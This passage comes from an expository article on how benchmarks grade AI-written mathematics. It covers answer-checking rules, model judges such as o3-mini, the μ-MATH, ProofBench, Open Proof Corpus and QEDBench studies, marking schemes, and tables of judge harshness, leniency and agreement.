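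The judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, receives the problem, the reference answer and the solver's full solution. Its prompt lists four steps: extract the final answer, make any transformations needed to compare it with the reference, compare the two, and conclude with yes or no. None of the steps involves checking the reasoning.

A problem counts as solved only if every part is right and complete. If the task is to find the saddle points of a function, the solver has to find all of them. One curve-sketching problem has eight parts, including the domain, three kinds of asymptote, and the intervals where the function rises and falls. A solver that gets each part right 90% of the time, independently of the others, would solve the whole problem 43% of the time. The rule is easy to apply, but a solver gets zero for one wrong answer, just as it would for eight. Chernyshev and colleagues suggest partial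 credit as future work.

OpenAI's o1 solved 93.1% of the text-only problems in U-MATH's results, which include models up to January 2025. U-MATH acknowledged that this part of the benchmark was nearing saturation. Attention has since moved to harder problems and to proofs, partly because a right answer doesn't guarantee a valid argument. IMProofBench, discussed below, examines how the two are related.

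### Why comparing two answers takes judgement

Equivalent expressions can look nothing alike. For one derivative, the reference answer contains the fraction

(−128x⁷ + 66x⁶ − 84x + 45) / (−24x⁸ + 12x⁷ − 36x² + 18x)

where a solver had

½ · (5/x + 12x⁵/(2x⁶ + 3) + 2/(3(1 − 2x)))

Putting the second expression over a common denominator shows that the two are equal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, acting as judge, judged the expressions completely different and marked the solution wrong. Qwen2.5-Math 72B, a model specialised in mathematics, worked through the algebra and marked it correct.

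Two correct antiderivatives can also differ by a constant. For one integral, the reference answer is equivalent to cot⁶(10x)/63 + cot⁴(10x)/42 + C, and a solver's answer to csc⁶(10x)/63 − csc⁴(10x)/42 + C. Without the C, the two differ by 1/126, so a program that subtracts one from the other and checks for zero would reject a correct answer.

Comparing derivatives fixes that case but can fail when a function has several branches. Suppose the problem is to integrate 1/(1 + x²). The textbook answer is arctan x + C, and a solver gives −arctan(1/x) + C. The solver's answer has the right derivative at every x except 0, where it is undefined and jumps by π. Using it to integrate from −1 to 1 gives −π/2 instead of π/2, even though the integrand is positive. The answer is fine if the problem concerns only positive x, but not if it concerns all x.

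Whether an answer is complete can depend on how the grader reads the question. If a question asks for "the logarithm of −1", the grader has to decide whether the author wanted only the principal value, πi, or all infinitely many solutions of e^z = −1.

Sometimes the problem itself omits a necessary condition. In one U-MATH problem, a particle has position s(t) = 2t³ − 3t² − 12t + 8, and the task is to find its velocity, its acceleration, and the times when it speeds up or slows down. It speeds up when velocity and acceleration have the same sign, which happens for t between −1 and ½ and for t above 2. The reference answer is (0, ½) and (2, ∞), which is right only if time can't be negative, a condition missing from the problem. Under the all-parts rule, a solver who includes the interval from −1 to 0 gets no credit, even with the correct velocity and acceleration. Lecturers might disagree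 about whether including it is a mistake or a reasonable reading of the question, just as they can apply different standards to proofs.

### UGMathBench: rules in place of a judge

*UGMathBench* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a program to grade final answers. It contains 5,062 problems from the online homework system of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, with answers sorted into ten types, such as a number, an interval or an ordered list. The prompt specifies which type of answer to give and how to word the last sentence. The program extracts the answer and compares it with the reference answer under the rules for that type, with some tolerance for rounding.

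In the homework system, a person can settle a question of judgement in advance. For one integration problem, the author set the software to compare antiderivatives and had the page print "+ C" beside the answer box, so students couldn't lose credit for forgetting it.

Fixed rules always give the same answer the same grade, but they reject some correct answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) tested rule-based checkers on mathematical answers. Gupta and Joshi's survey, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), reports that at least 99% of the answers these checkers accepted were right, but that on average they rejected 7% to 14% of correct ones. The survey also reports that *TinyV* (2025) examined 226,000 rejected responses and found that 38.5% were correct. These had usually been rejected because of differences in language, formatting or notation.

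The results of automatic checking depend heavily on the checker's settings. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) tested four checkers on rewritten reference answers that were mathematically identical to the originals. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them. One checker was also too lenient with large numbers. It allowed a relative error of one in 10,000, which is sensible for a measurement, but in a counting problem it would wrongly accept 10,001 when the right answer was 10,000.

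Checking errors could also distort UGMathBench's main measure. Each problem has three versions with different numbers, and *effective accuracy* is the share of problems that a solver gets right in all three. OpenAI's o1-mini averaged 68.0% on single versions but had an effective accuracy of 56.3%, a difference that Xu and colleagues call a reasoning gap. But if a checker wrongly rejected 5% of correct answers at random, a perfect solver would average 95% and get all three versions right only 86% of the time, a 9-point gap unrelated to its reasoning. The real effect is probably smaller, because an awkward answer format tends to cause checking errors in all three versions of a problem. Xu and colleagues also found that calculation errors were the largest category among the o1-mini failures they examined.

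Xu and colleagues have since added a model-based check to their code. *From Accuracy to Robustness* describes a way to combine rules with a model judge. The rules check every answer first, and the judge rechecks only the ones they reject, because the rules' acceptances are reliable.

### μ-MATH: a test for judges

Chernyshev and colleagues also built μ-MATH, a test of how well judges compare answers. They chose 271 text-only U-MATH problems that their experts considered hard to grade, and collected 1,084 solutions from four models (Qwen2.5 72B, Llama-3.1 8B, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro). Software first checked whether each answer was formally equivalent to the reference. Solutions that matched counted as correct, and experts labelled the rest, about 40%, by hand.

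The main measure is the *macro F1 score*, the average of a judge's F1 scores for correct and incorrect solutions. The F1 score for correct solutions is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of solutions judged correct that are correct) and recall (the share of correct solutions that are judged correct). The score for incorrect solutions is defined the same way. A judge that tossed a coin would score about 50 on μ-MATH. The table gives the scores of eight judges with two prompts, one with only an instruction to think step by step and one with the four steps above. The harshness and leniency rates are for the four-step prompt.

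| Judge | F1, simple prompt | F1, four-step prompt | Harshness rate | Leniency rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 90.2 | 90.1 | 8.6% | 11.4% |
| o3-mini | 89.8 | 89.6 | 11.0% | 9.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.8 | 84.3 | 22.7% | 7.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 69.8 | 81.5 | 21.5% | 15.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 81.2 | 80.2 | 10.8% | 29.2% |
| GPT-4o | 74.2 | 77.4 | 29.9% | 14.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68.1 | 74.8 | 37.5% | 10.5% |
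| Qwen2.5-Math 72B | 75.5 | 74.0 | 19.1% | 33.2% |

The four-step prompt raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score by almost 12 points and hardly affected o1 or o3-mini. It lowered Llama-3.1 70B's score from 68.2 to 61.0, partly because the share of its responses without a clear verdict rose from 5.0% to 13.8%. Reporting a benchmark's judge without the prompt therefore omits important information.

Some judges were too harsh and others too lenient. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2.5-Math 72B had nearly the same F1 score, but Claude failed over a third of the correct solutions and Qwen passed a third of the incorrect ones. After reading many of the judges' responses, Chernyshev and colleagues concluded that lenient judges tend to follow the solution through long derivations, which helps them recognise correct answers in unusual forms but also leads them to accept wrong ones, while harsh judges stay close to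 the wording of the reference answer. Gupta and Joshi conclude that model judges usually err towards passing answers, citing one that passed 33.6% of incorrect answers and failed 16.2% of correct ones on a set of school competition problems. The μ-MATH results suggest, though, that the direction of the bias depends on the model, so benchmark designers need to measure it for the judge they use.

Accuracy also depended on which model wrote the solution. Judges generally did better on Llama's solutions and worse on Qwen's. As a judge, o1 had F1 scores of 94.4 and 86.1, respectively. These uneven errors can change the ranking of solvers, and adding more problems won't average them out.

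These error rates are higher than those for U-MATH as a whole, because μ-MATH contains only problems that are hard to grade. If o3-mini marked 11% of correct solutions wrong across the whole benchmark, a perfect solver would score only 89%. But o3-mini gave o1 93.1% on the text-only problems.

The rates are also out of date, since even the newest judges in the table are from January 2025. The olympiad answer judge that Luong and colleagues built later that year did much better, though with different problems and reference answers. In another test that Gupta and Joshi cite, accuracy still fell on hard comparisons, by about 20 points for general language models and about 8 for the best systems. A stronger judge will make fewer algebra mistakes, but it still can't determine from the particle problem whether the author meant to exclude negative times.

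### Wrong and ambiguous answer keys

A reference answer can be wrong, or right under only one reading of the problem. A sample problem from U-MATH asks for the volume of the region inside the cylinder x² + y² = 1 and between the paraboloids z = 1 − x² − y² and z = x² + y². The reference answer is π/4.

The two surfaces cross at a distance of 1/√2 from the axis. The region between them inside that distance has volume π/4. The ring between them from there to the cylinder wall, where the other paraboloid is on top, also has volume π/4. A solver who takes the wording literally will add the two and answer π/2. Textbooks would usually count only the inner part, but then the cylinder has no effect on the answer and there was no reason to mention it. Both readings are defensible, and a judge that follows the answer key will mark one of them wrong.

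Xu and colleagues estimated that 2.7% of UGMathBench's questions are badly posed. They inspected all 300 versions of 100 problems on which o1-mini had failed at least one version, and found 19 with flaws such as undefined variables or tables too complicated for a text prompt. They then scaled that rate by the share of all problems, about 44%, that o1-mini had failed in this way. The estimate doesn't show how many reference answers are wrong.

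Students' results suggest that few answer keys are wrong. In another random sample of 100 problems, each completed by at least 99 students, the average accuracy on the final attempt was 96.1%. Students can rarely get an answer accepted if the key is wrong, so the sample can't contain many wrong keys. Most benchmarks lack this check because no class of students has worked through their problems.

Xu and colleagues argue that the bad questions don't affect their main claims, since no model can solve them. That was reasonable when the best solver averaged 68%. But if 2.7% of the questions are unsolvable, no solver can score above about 97%, and small differences near that limit may depend more on the answer key than on the solvers.

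Formal proofs don't remove the problem, because someone still has to write a formal statement that matches the intended one. A 2026 audit of five formal benchmarks, cited by Gupta and Joshi, reported 4,833 faults, 398 of them confirmed by machine. Vacuous statements inflated scores, and statements that were impossible to prove lowered them.

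## Competition proofs: right-or-wrong verdicts and marks out of seven

Organisers of mathematics competitions have long experience of grading proofs. For each problem, they usually prepare an official solution and a *marking scheme*, a rubric for that one problem. Researchers who wanted to grade AI-written proofs therefore began with competition problems. University exercises often have a model solution but no marking scheme, and new research problems may have neither, so a grading method that relies on these documents may not work for them.

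### One verdict per proof

*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,062 proofs that six language models wrote for 1,010 problems. About 84% of the problems are at high-school level, and the rest come from competitions for undergraduates. Thirteen graders labelled the proofs correct or incorrect and gave a short written reason for each label. All of them had competed at the IMO or reached the final stages of their country's selection for it. They saw the official solution where there was one. They used one set of guidelines for the whole corpus rather than a marking scheme for each problem. The guidelines specified which omissions and how many mistakes were allowed in a correct proof.

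The guidelines came from a pilot phase in which four experienced graders read about 300 proofs. About 35% of these proofs had two graders. The researchers encouraged the graders to ask about every small ambiguity, then revised the instructions. In the full corpus, about 10% of the proofs had two graders, who agreed on 90.4% of them. If 43% of these double-graded proofs were correct, as in the full corpus, chance agreement would be about 51% and kappa about 0.80.

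Dekoninck and colleagues convert the 90.4% into an error rate for a single grader. Suppose each grader is wrong with probability *p*, independently of the other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

0.904 = (1 − *p*)² + *p*²

and *p* is about 5%. But an error that one grader misses is probably hard for the other to see too, and if both miss it, they count as agreeing. If 4% of the proofs contained an error that nobody would notice, agreement could still be 90.4% while each grader was wrong about 9% of the time.

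A coordinator reviewed the disagreements and found that most came from errors that one grader had overlooked, so clearer instructions could not have prevented them. In Weber's study, by contrast, all eight mathematicians noticed the gap in the student's proof about divisibility by 3 but disagreed about whether to accept it. The guidelines probably explain much of this difference, because they told graders which omissions to forgive. Olympiad contestants also know roughly which theorems they may cite. University courses differ on this, so a benchmark that draws on many courses would have to state for each problem what the solver may assume.

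Graders could abstain if they lacked the expertise or found a proof too convoluted. They could also mark a verdict as uncertain, which they did for fewer than 3% of proofs. Verdicts differed on 9.6% of the proofs marked by two graders, so many disagreements were probably between two confident graders. This is consistent with graders missing errors, because a grader who hasn't noticed a mistake has no reason to feel unsure. Abstentions inflate the agreement rate by removing proofs that are hard to grade. Abstentions would be more common in research mathematics, where few people can follow any given proof, and the agreement rate would then cover a smaller share of the solutions.

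### Summaries that point out possible errors

After several hundred proofs, the researchers began to show graders a summary of each proof by OpenAI's o4-mini. The summaries listed possible gaps and missing steps but gave no verdict. Graders reported that the summaries made them faster and better at finding errors. The summaries could also have biased graders, who might have come to believe that a sound step was wrong or paid less attention to steps that o4-mini had not flagged.

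To test for bias, Dekoninck and colleagues had o4-mini grade proofs itself and compared its agreement with the graders before and after they began receiving the summaries. They found no significant difference and concluded that the summaries had introduced no bias. That conclusion is too strong, because agreement would rise both if graders copied o4-mini's mistakes and if its warnings helped them find real errors. The graders said the warnings did help, so agreement should have risen somewhat. Either the effect was small or something else lowered agreement.

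The researchers made other changes as well, adding harder competitions when the solvers did well, replacing one solver partway through, and continuing to refine the instructions. The comparison may also have been too imprecise. If 400 proofs came before the change and 4,600 after it, with agreement around 84%, the difference would have a 95% margin of error of nearly 4 percentage points.

A better test would show the summary to only one of two graders, chosen at random, and have a third person check the disputed proofs. Graders who know the mathematics less well would probably rely on the summary more, so finding no effect among olympiad experts is weak evidence about university or research proofs. The researchers withheld the summaries in experiments where o4-mini chose among several proofs.

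On a test set of 292 proofs, OpenAI's GPT-5 agreed with the human verdict 89.3% of the time, or 90.8% by majority vote over five runs. Dekoninck and colleagues call this human-level because two graders agreed on 90.4% of the double-marked proofs. On 560 solutions to problems from the Putnam, a competition for undergraduates in the United States and Canada, GPT-5 fell to 83.6% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 85.4% to 70.9%, while o4-mini stayed at 83.8%. This pattern would appear if o4-mini's summaries had influenced the Putnam verdicts, but it could equally result from differences in which errors each model tends to miss.

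### Marks out of seven

ProofBench is the dataset from *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, which Ma and colleagues presented at the AI conference ICLR in 2026. It contains 435 proofs for 145 problems from six competitions. OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 generated the proofs, and five experts with Putnam or national olympiad experience graded them.

Few competitions publish their marking schemes, so Ma and colleagues had a language model write them from the problem and its official solutions. To choose the model, two experts rated schemes by o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for 18 problems, on a scale from 0 (completely wrong) to 3 (as good as an expert's). They preferred Gemini's. In a later round, both experts gave 35 of 36 schemes a 2 or a 3. They considered about 85% of the schemes in the final dataset reasonable and of high quality.

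One scheme is for a problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). A real polynomial P of degree *n* has distinct nonzero roots, and every divisor of P of a certain smaller degree *k* has a coefficient equal to zero. Contestants must prove that P has a nonreal root. The official solution assumes that all the roots are real and derives a contradiction.

| Step | Points |
|---|---|
| Reduce the problem to the case *n* = *k* + 1 | 1 |
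| Remove each root in turn. This gives *n* divisors, each with a zero among its *n* − 2 middle coefficients, so two of them have a zero in the same position | 2 |
| Deduce that removing both of those roots leaves a polynomial with two neighbouring zero coefficients | 2 |
| Prove that such a polynomial can't have all its roots real and distinct | 2 |

A solver with a flawed proof of the last step gets at most 5 points. The third step works only because the two removed roots are different, but a solver who fails to use this loses only 1 point, because the scheme counts it as a minor gap. Another grader might have called it a logical error and deducted more. The scheme reduces such differences in standards by fixing the deduction in advance.

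The experts complained mainly that many schemes gave points for merely stating a lemma or formula. The schemes also tended to tie partial credit to the steps of the official solution. For one problem, the model's scheme gave partial credit for steps in the official solution, while the human-written scheme gave it according to how strong a bound the contestant had proved, by any method. Tying credit to an official solution would do more harm in research mathematics, where solvers have none to follow.

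Before the main grading, two experts independently scored 108 solutions to 36 problems, discussed their disagreements, refined the protocol and shared what they had learned with the other experts. Experts used the scheme as a guide to the expected solution, so an unusual but valid proof could earn full marks. A second expert also scored 41% of the solutions, and the two scores were within one point of each other in 87.5% of those cases. If the scores were further apart, the two experts discussed the proof until they agreed whether it was wrong (0), partial (1–3), nearly complete (4–6) or fully correct (7), and then settled on a score.

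The experts worked together in meeting rooms and could consult an AI-generated judgment of each proof. Both practices probably made them agree more often, and the judgments could have influenced the grades more directly than o4-mini's summaries did. If the experts adopted mistakes from those judgments, a judge that made the same mistakes would look more accurate than it was.

Even with a marking scheme, experts often differ by a point. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) had two experts grade 48 solutions to the six USAMO 2025 problems. They had planted errors in the solutions to match particular deductions in the marking scheme. The experts gave the same score to 58% of the solutions and scores within one point of each other to 85%. Their quadratic weighted kappa was 0.76.

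### What a reference solution and a marking scheme contribute

Ma and colleagues tested six judges on ProofBench with and without each document. The table gives the mean absolute error in points out of 7.

| Judge | Neither | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
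| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

The marking scheme helped every judge more than the reference solution did. Adding the reference solution to the scheme helped only o3, and it made all six judges more generous. The scheme already lists the main steps, so the reference solution may have added little.

With neither document, all six judges scored proofs too high on average, by between 0.92 points (o3) and 2.61 points (GPT-4o). (Gonzalez and colleagues examine judges' leniency on university proofs.) The extra points went mainly to bad proofs. Without the documents, o3 gave 1.7 points more than with them to proofs that the experts had scored from 0 to 2, and 0.8 points less to proofs scored from 5 to 7. On one Putnam problem, o3 without the documents called a proof essentially correct and gave it 7. With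 them, it found that a key inequality fails for some values and gave the same proof 1.

Part of the benefit of giving the judge a marking scheme came from using the same scheme as the experts. Ma and colleagues found that o3's error was 1.33 with the reference solution alone and 0.96 when it also had the scheme the experts used. With a new scheme generated by the same model and prompt as the experts' one, the error was 1.16, and with a scheme o3 had written itself, it was 1.20. More than half of the gain therefore disappeared when the scheme changed. The new schemes were probably about as good as the old ones, but they divided the points differently. A university benchmark could have a model write its schemes, but the human graders and the judge would need to use the same ones, and the choice of scheme would then affect the scores.

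A reference solution makes less difference when the judge only has to mark a proof right or wrong. In the Open Proof Corpus, adding the official solution lowered GPT-5's accuracy by 0.3 percentage points and raised o3's by 2.8. The small model R1-Qwen3-8B gained the most, 4.7 points, but none of the changes was statistically significant. Finding a fatal error requires understanding the proof, while giving partial credit also requires knowing how much of a full solution is missing. This is a reason to ask for a right-or-wrong verdict rather than a mark out of seven when a problem has no known solution.

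ProofGrader, the judge that Ma and colleagues recommend, runs o3 five times with both documents and takes the median mark. Its error was 0.93, compared with an average of 0.98 for single runs. On proofs by two much weaker solvers, the error was 0.43, because at least 70% of those proofs deserved a 0 and were easy to grade. A judge's error can therefore rise as solvers improve, even if the judge stays the same.

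### Choosing between a verdict and a mark

Ma and colleagues also argue for the finer scale with an experiment on selecting proofs. For each of 29 problems, o3 wrote 16 proofs and a judge chose the one it rated highest. Human graders gave ProofGrader's choices an average score of 4.14 and a simple right-or-wrong judge's choices 2.48. Always choosing the best proof would have given 4.62. A right-or-wrong judge can't rank two proofs if it passed both or failed both. But ProofGrader also had a marking scheme and five runs, so the scale accounts for only part of the difference.

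A similar experiment by Dekoninck and colleagues suggests that the scale alone adds little. They had o4-mini choose among eight of its own proofs for problems that have no marking schemes in the corpus. Scoring the proofs from 0 to 7 worked about as well as judging them right or wrong, and comparing them in pairs beat both by about 10 percentage points. But on the 29 problems with marking schemes, ProofGrader did better than pairwise comparison. Pairwise comparison may therefore be most useful when there is no marking scheme, though it can't show whether the chosen proof is correct.

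The poster for *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* describes a proof from the 2025 IMO that an expert scored 6 out of 7. A judge using a 0–7 scale also gave it 6, but a right-or-wrong judge rejected it for an incorrect inequality and a false auxiliary claim. Rejecting it is a mistake if the aim is to find the best available proof, but defensible if the aim is to count the theorems a solver has fully proved. Scores let readers choose a pass mark afterwards, but experts agree less often on exact scores than on verdicts, and partial credit is largely a matter of taste without a marking scheme.

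### Good rankings from rough grades

The proof judge that Luong and colleagues built for their benchmark IMO-ProofBench ranked 14 AI systems much as experts did (correlations of 0.96 and 0.93). On IMO-GradingBench, their test of judges on single proofs, the best model classified only 54.0% of the proofs correctly. Averaging scores across proofs helped the first result, as did giving the judge extra documents.

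ProofBench helps to separate the two effects because it tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model behind the IMO-ProofBench judge. Providing both documents reduced Gemini's error by about a third, from 2.11 to 1.34 points. Averaging over problems has to reduce the remaining error. With both documents, Gemini's errors varied around its average generosity with a standard deviation of roughly 1.6 points. If the errors are independent, an average over 30 problems has an uncertainty of about 0.3 points, or 4% of the scale, which is small compared with the spread of the 14 systems' scores.

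Averaging doesn't remove the generosity, about 0.6 points per proof, so the scores would need a separate correction. A university benchmark with ten problems per subject would also have a random error of about 7% in each subject average, too much to separate solvers of similar strength.

On 170 internal Google systems, the correlation on the advanced problems fell to 0.87. These systems' scores may have been closer together; if the judge's errors were the same size as before, a spread about 30% smaller would explain the drop. The judge may also have been less accurate because it was grading related models. On ProofBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro had an error of 1.62 points on its own proofs, which it overrated by 1.42, and about 1.2 points on the other solvers' proofs. Dekoninck and colleagues found that o3, o4-mini and Gemini each judged their own proofs less accurately than other models' proofs.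 Benchmark designers should therefore check a solver's grades separately when the judge is a related model.

### Panels of inexpensive judges

In August 2026, Grayzel asked whether inexpensive models could replace the strongest ones as judges. All the judges saw the reference solution but not the marking scheme. They graded 200 solutions from IMO-GradingBench. Of the three judges with downloadable weights, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the human pass-or-fail decision on 87.5% of solutions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 86.0% and Gemma-4-31B on 79.5%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 agreed on 85.5% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on 84.0%. Grading all 200 cost $0.32 with GPT-OSS, $32.45 with Opus, and $7.07 or $28.61 with Gemini, depending on how much reasoning it did. The sample was too small to rank the leaders, but it showed that GPT-OSS and DeepSeek were unlikely to be more than 5 percentage points worse than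 the expensive models.

Grayzel then ran the three inexpensive judges on all 1,000 solutions. Human graders had passed 341 of them and failed 659. The counts below were calculated from the published rates.

| Judge or rule | Human-passed proofs that it passed | Human-failed proofs that it passed | Harshness rate | Leniency rate | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 325 | 183 | 4.7% | 27.8% | 80.1% |
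| GPT-OSS-120B | 303 | 120 | 11.1% | 18.2% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 277 | 63 | 18.8% | 9.6% | 87.3% |
| Majority of the three | 311 | 107 | 8.8% | 16.2% | 86.3% |
| All three must pass | 265 | 45 | 22.3% | 6.8% | 87.9% |

Requiring unanimity instead of a majority stopped 62 bad proofs from passing but rejected another 46 good ones. Overall agreement was slightly higher with unanimity, but only because most of the proofs were bad. If good and bad proofs had equal total weight, agreement would be 87.5% with a majority and 85.4% with unanimity. Unanimity makes sense if someone will rely on every proof that passes, and a majority makes sense if the aim is to avoid rejecting good ones.

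Neither rule clearly beat DeepSeek alone, because the judges tended to be wrong about the same proofs. If their errors had been independent, only about 3 of the 659 failed proofs would have passed all three judges, but 45 did. Human graders had given 32 of those 45 a borderline score of 4 or 5. The judges could give only 0, 1, 6 or 7, and 6 was the pass mark, so they could not score a proof as mostly right without passing it.

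Grayzel had a stronger model, GPT-5.5, regrade 40 of the proofs on which the unanimous rule and the human disagreed, without showing it either grade. It agreed with the human on 22 and with the judges on 18. Its decision often depended on one technical question, such as whether a solver may cite a classical theorem without proving it. A stronger judge doesn't resolve such disagreements, and they would be more common on university problems without an agreed list of permitted theorems.

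The two rules showed the same trade-off on ProofBench. Unanimity cut wrong passes from 21 to 7, but it also cut correct passes from 77 to 55. The judges' ranking by kappa changed, with Gemma going from worst to best and DeepSeek from best to worst. Anyone choosing a judge for university proofs therefore needs to test it on such proofs.

### Judging without a reference solution

Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, gave judges only the problem and the proof, as with a new research result. They compared four smaller open models with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on IMO-GradingBench, ProofBench and a third set of competition proofs. Their main measure, *balanced accuracy*, averages a judge's accuracy on correct proofs and on incorrect ones. It ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The smaller models were also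 up to 25 percentage points less likely to give the same verdict three times in a row.

The smaller models' main weakness was leniency. Their leniency rate was 13.3 percentage points higher on average than the larger models', while their harshness rate was only 1.1 points higher. (Naik and colleagues call a wrongly accepted proof a false negative, and Grayzel calls it a false positive.) GPT-OSS-120B sometimes repeated a flawed argument and approved it, and sometimes supplied a missing argument itself without noticing that the solver had left it out. Stricter instructions can make a model too harsh. A prompt that demanded step-by-step checking led GPT-5.2 to reject correct proofs, which lowered its balanced accuracy by 27.3 points.

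These results seem to conflict with Grayzel's, in which the inexpensive judges kept up. Grayzel attributes this to the reference solution, which spares the judge from working out the mathematics itself. That is plausible, and in the Open Proof Corpus the official solution also helped a small model more than GPT-5, though not significantly. But the two studies also differed in their models, prompts and pass marks. Naik and colleagues counted only a 7 as correct in their main results, so a proof graded 6 for a minor flaw counted as incorrect. Nobody has yet run the same judges with and without a reference solution at this scale with everything else fixed, so it remains uncertain how much a reference solution helps inexpensive judges.

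Naik and colleagues largely closed the gap with different prompts. They had one model grade each proof 12 times, five times with a general prompt and once with each of seven specialised prompts, such as one to check whether the conditions of every cited theorem hold. A proof passed if at least eight of the 12 verdicts were favourable. On ProofBench, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%, and the share of proofs with the same result in all three runs from 76.8% to 92.0%.

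Running the best single prompt 12 times worked less well, because repeated runs tend to miss the same errors. Ospanov and colleagues likewise found that a majority vote over 16 runs with one prompt improved weighted kappa by only about 5% over a single run. The specialised prompts need no reference solution during grading, which makes them attractive for university and research problems. But the researchers tuned the panel on 200 human-graded proofs, chose the final version using another 400, and tested it only on competition mathematics.

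Partial credit is harder to give without a marking scheme. In Ospanov and colleagues' tests of 14 models on the USAMO solutions with planted errors, no judge reached a weighted kappa of 0.70, even with the reference solution and the scheme. Without them, the best judge reached 0.53, while the two experts, who had a scheme, reached 0.76. The researchers improved some judges by having the model write an argument for each of the eight possible scores and then use further runs on the most convincing arguments. This raised Gemini 3 Pro from 0.45 to 0.63, but it requires a reference solution and a marking scheme.

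## QEDBench: experts and language models grade the same university proofs

University exercises, unlike competition problems, rarely come with marking schemes, so Gonzalez and colleagues prepared two rubrics for each QEDBench problem, one for expert readers and one for a particular course. Human experts graded AI-written proofs with the expert rubric, and seven language-model judges graded the same proofs with each rubric in turn.

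### Problems, solvers and graders

The 272 problems cover analysis, complex analysis, abstract algebra, discrete mathematics, probability, ordinary differential equations, number theory, combinatorics, algorithms and graph theory. They come from textbooks and doctoral qualifying exams, at late undergraduate or early graduate level. The researchers reworded every problem to make memorised solutions harder to recognise, then had OpenAI's o3-deep-research search the web for solutions. It found solutions for 88 problems and none for 126, and the other 58 cases were unclear. Experts passed 70.4% of the proofs for problems with solutions online and 69.3% for those without, so memorisation probably had little effect.

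The five solvers were OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro and o3-deep-research, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each solver made one attempt at each problem, for a total of 1,360 solutions. A solver that returned nothing after repeated tries got a zero.

The 48 experts had at least taken doctoral-level courses, and some held a PhD in mathematics or theoretical computer science. Each worked only on problems in fields they publish in. They gave every solution one of the six scores from 0 to 1, explained the score, and marked the errors in the text. A score of 0.9 or more counted as a pass. The work took over 1,000 hours, or about 44 minutes per solution if one expert read each.

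The judges were GPT-5.2 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3.0 Pro, Grok 4, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick. Their prompt contained the rubric and the solution, but no reference solution or separate statement of the problem. Each judge had to reply with only a score. A second prompt then showed the judge its score and asked for a justification.

### Two rubrics for one problem

GPT-5.2 Pro drafted the rubrics and Gemini 3.0 Pro checked them. The experts then revised the rubrics until they matched the experts' own grading. The expert rubric allows standard graduate-level theorems and lets solvers skip steps that a specialist would find trivial. The course-specific rubric imitates the grading of an undergraduate course and penalises solvers for using advanced theorems without proof.

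Gonzalez and colleagues illustrate the difference with a problem about a graph, a set of *n* vertices with edges joining some of them. For a set S of vertices, N(S) is the set of all vertices joined to at least one member of S. The solver may assume that, for some α > 0, N(S) has at least *n*/2 + α*n* vertices whenever S has exactly *n*/2. Given sets W₁, …, W_k of at least (1 − α)*n* vertices each, the solver must prove that one can walk along edges from a vertex in W₁ to one in W₂, and so on to W_k.

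The standard proof keeps track of the vertices that such a walk can reach. Let U₁ = W₁, and let U₂ be the vertices of W₂ that have a neighbour in U₁. Define U₃ from U₂ in the same way, and continue. If Uᵢ has at least *n*/2 vertices, choose exactly *n*/2 of them. These have at least *n*/2 + α*n* neighbours, and at least

(*n*/2 + α*n*) + (1 − α)*n* − *n* = *n*/2

of those neighbours lie in the next W. So every U has at least *n*/2 vertices, and in particular the last one isn't empty. Pick a vertex in it, then a neighbour in the previous U, and work backwards to the start.

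Both rubrics give 0.9 to a proof that omits the last step, which is to work backwards. They also have nearly the same rule for a solver who applies the condition to a set larger than *n*/2. The solver gets 0.9 if they show elsewhere that they know the condition covers only sets of size *n*/2, and 0.75 if they don't. The rubrics differ more over the bound on α. Since N(S) can't have more than *n* vertices, α is at most 1/2, which ensures that W₁ has at least *n*/2 vertices. Under the expert rubric, a proof that doesn't mention this can still get 0.9 and pass. The course-specific rubric gives 0.75, a fail, to a proof that assumes a bound on α without deriving it. It also forbids some tools, including advanced spectral graph theory.

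The course-specific rubric contains an error of its own. It requires α to be strictly less than 1/2 and lists α ≥ 1/2 as a contradictory assumption. But if four vertices are all joined to each other, any two of them together have all four as neighbours, so the condition holds with α = 1/2. A judge that followed the rubric strictly could penalise a solver who correctly allowed α = 1/2.

### Agreement on single proofs

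The experts passed 67.7% of the solutions. DeepSeek-V3 came closest, passing 72.2%, followed by GPT-5.2 Pro with 74.1%. Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2%. The table converts the published rates into counts for 1,000 proofs, of which the experts would pass 677 and fail 323.

| Judge | Expert-passed proofs that it passed | Expert-failed proofs that it passed | Harshness rate | Leniency rate | Agreement | Kappa |
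|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 594 | 128 | 12.3% | 39.6% | 79% | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 618 | 123 | 8.7% | 38.0% | 82% | 0.56 |
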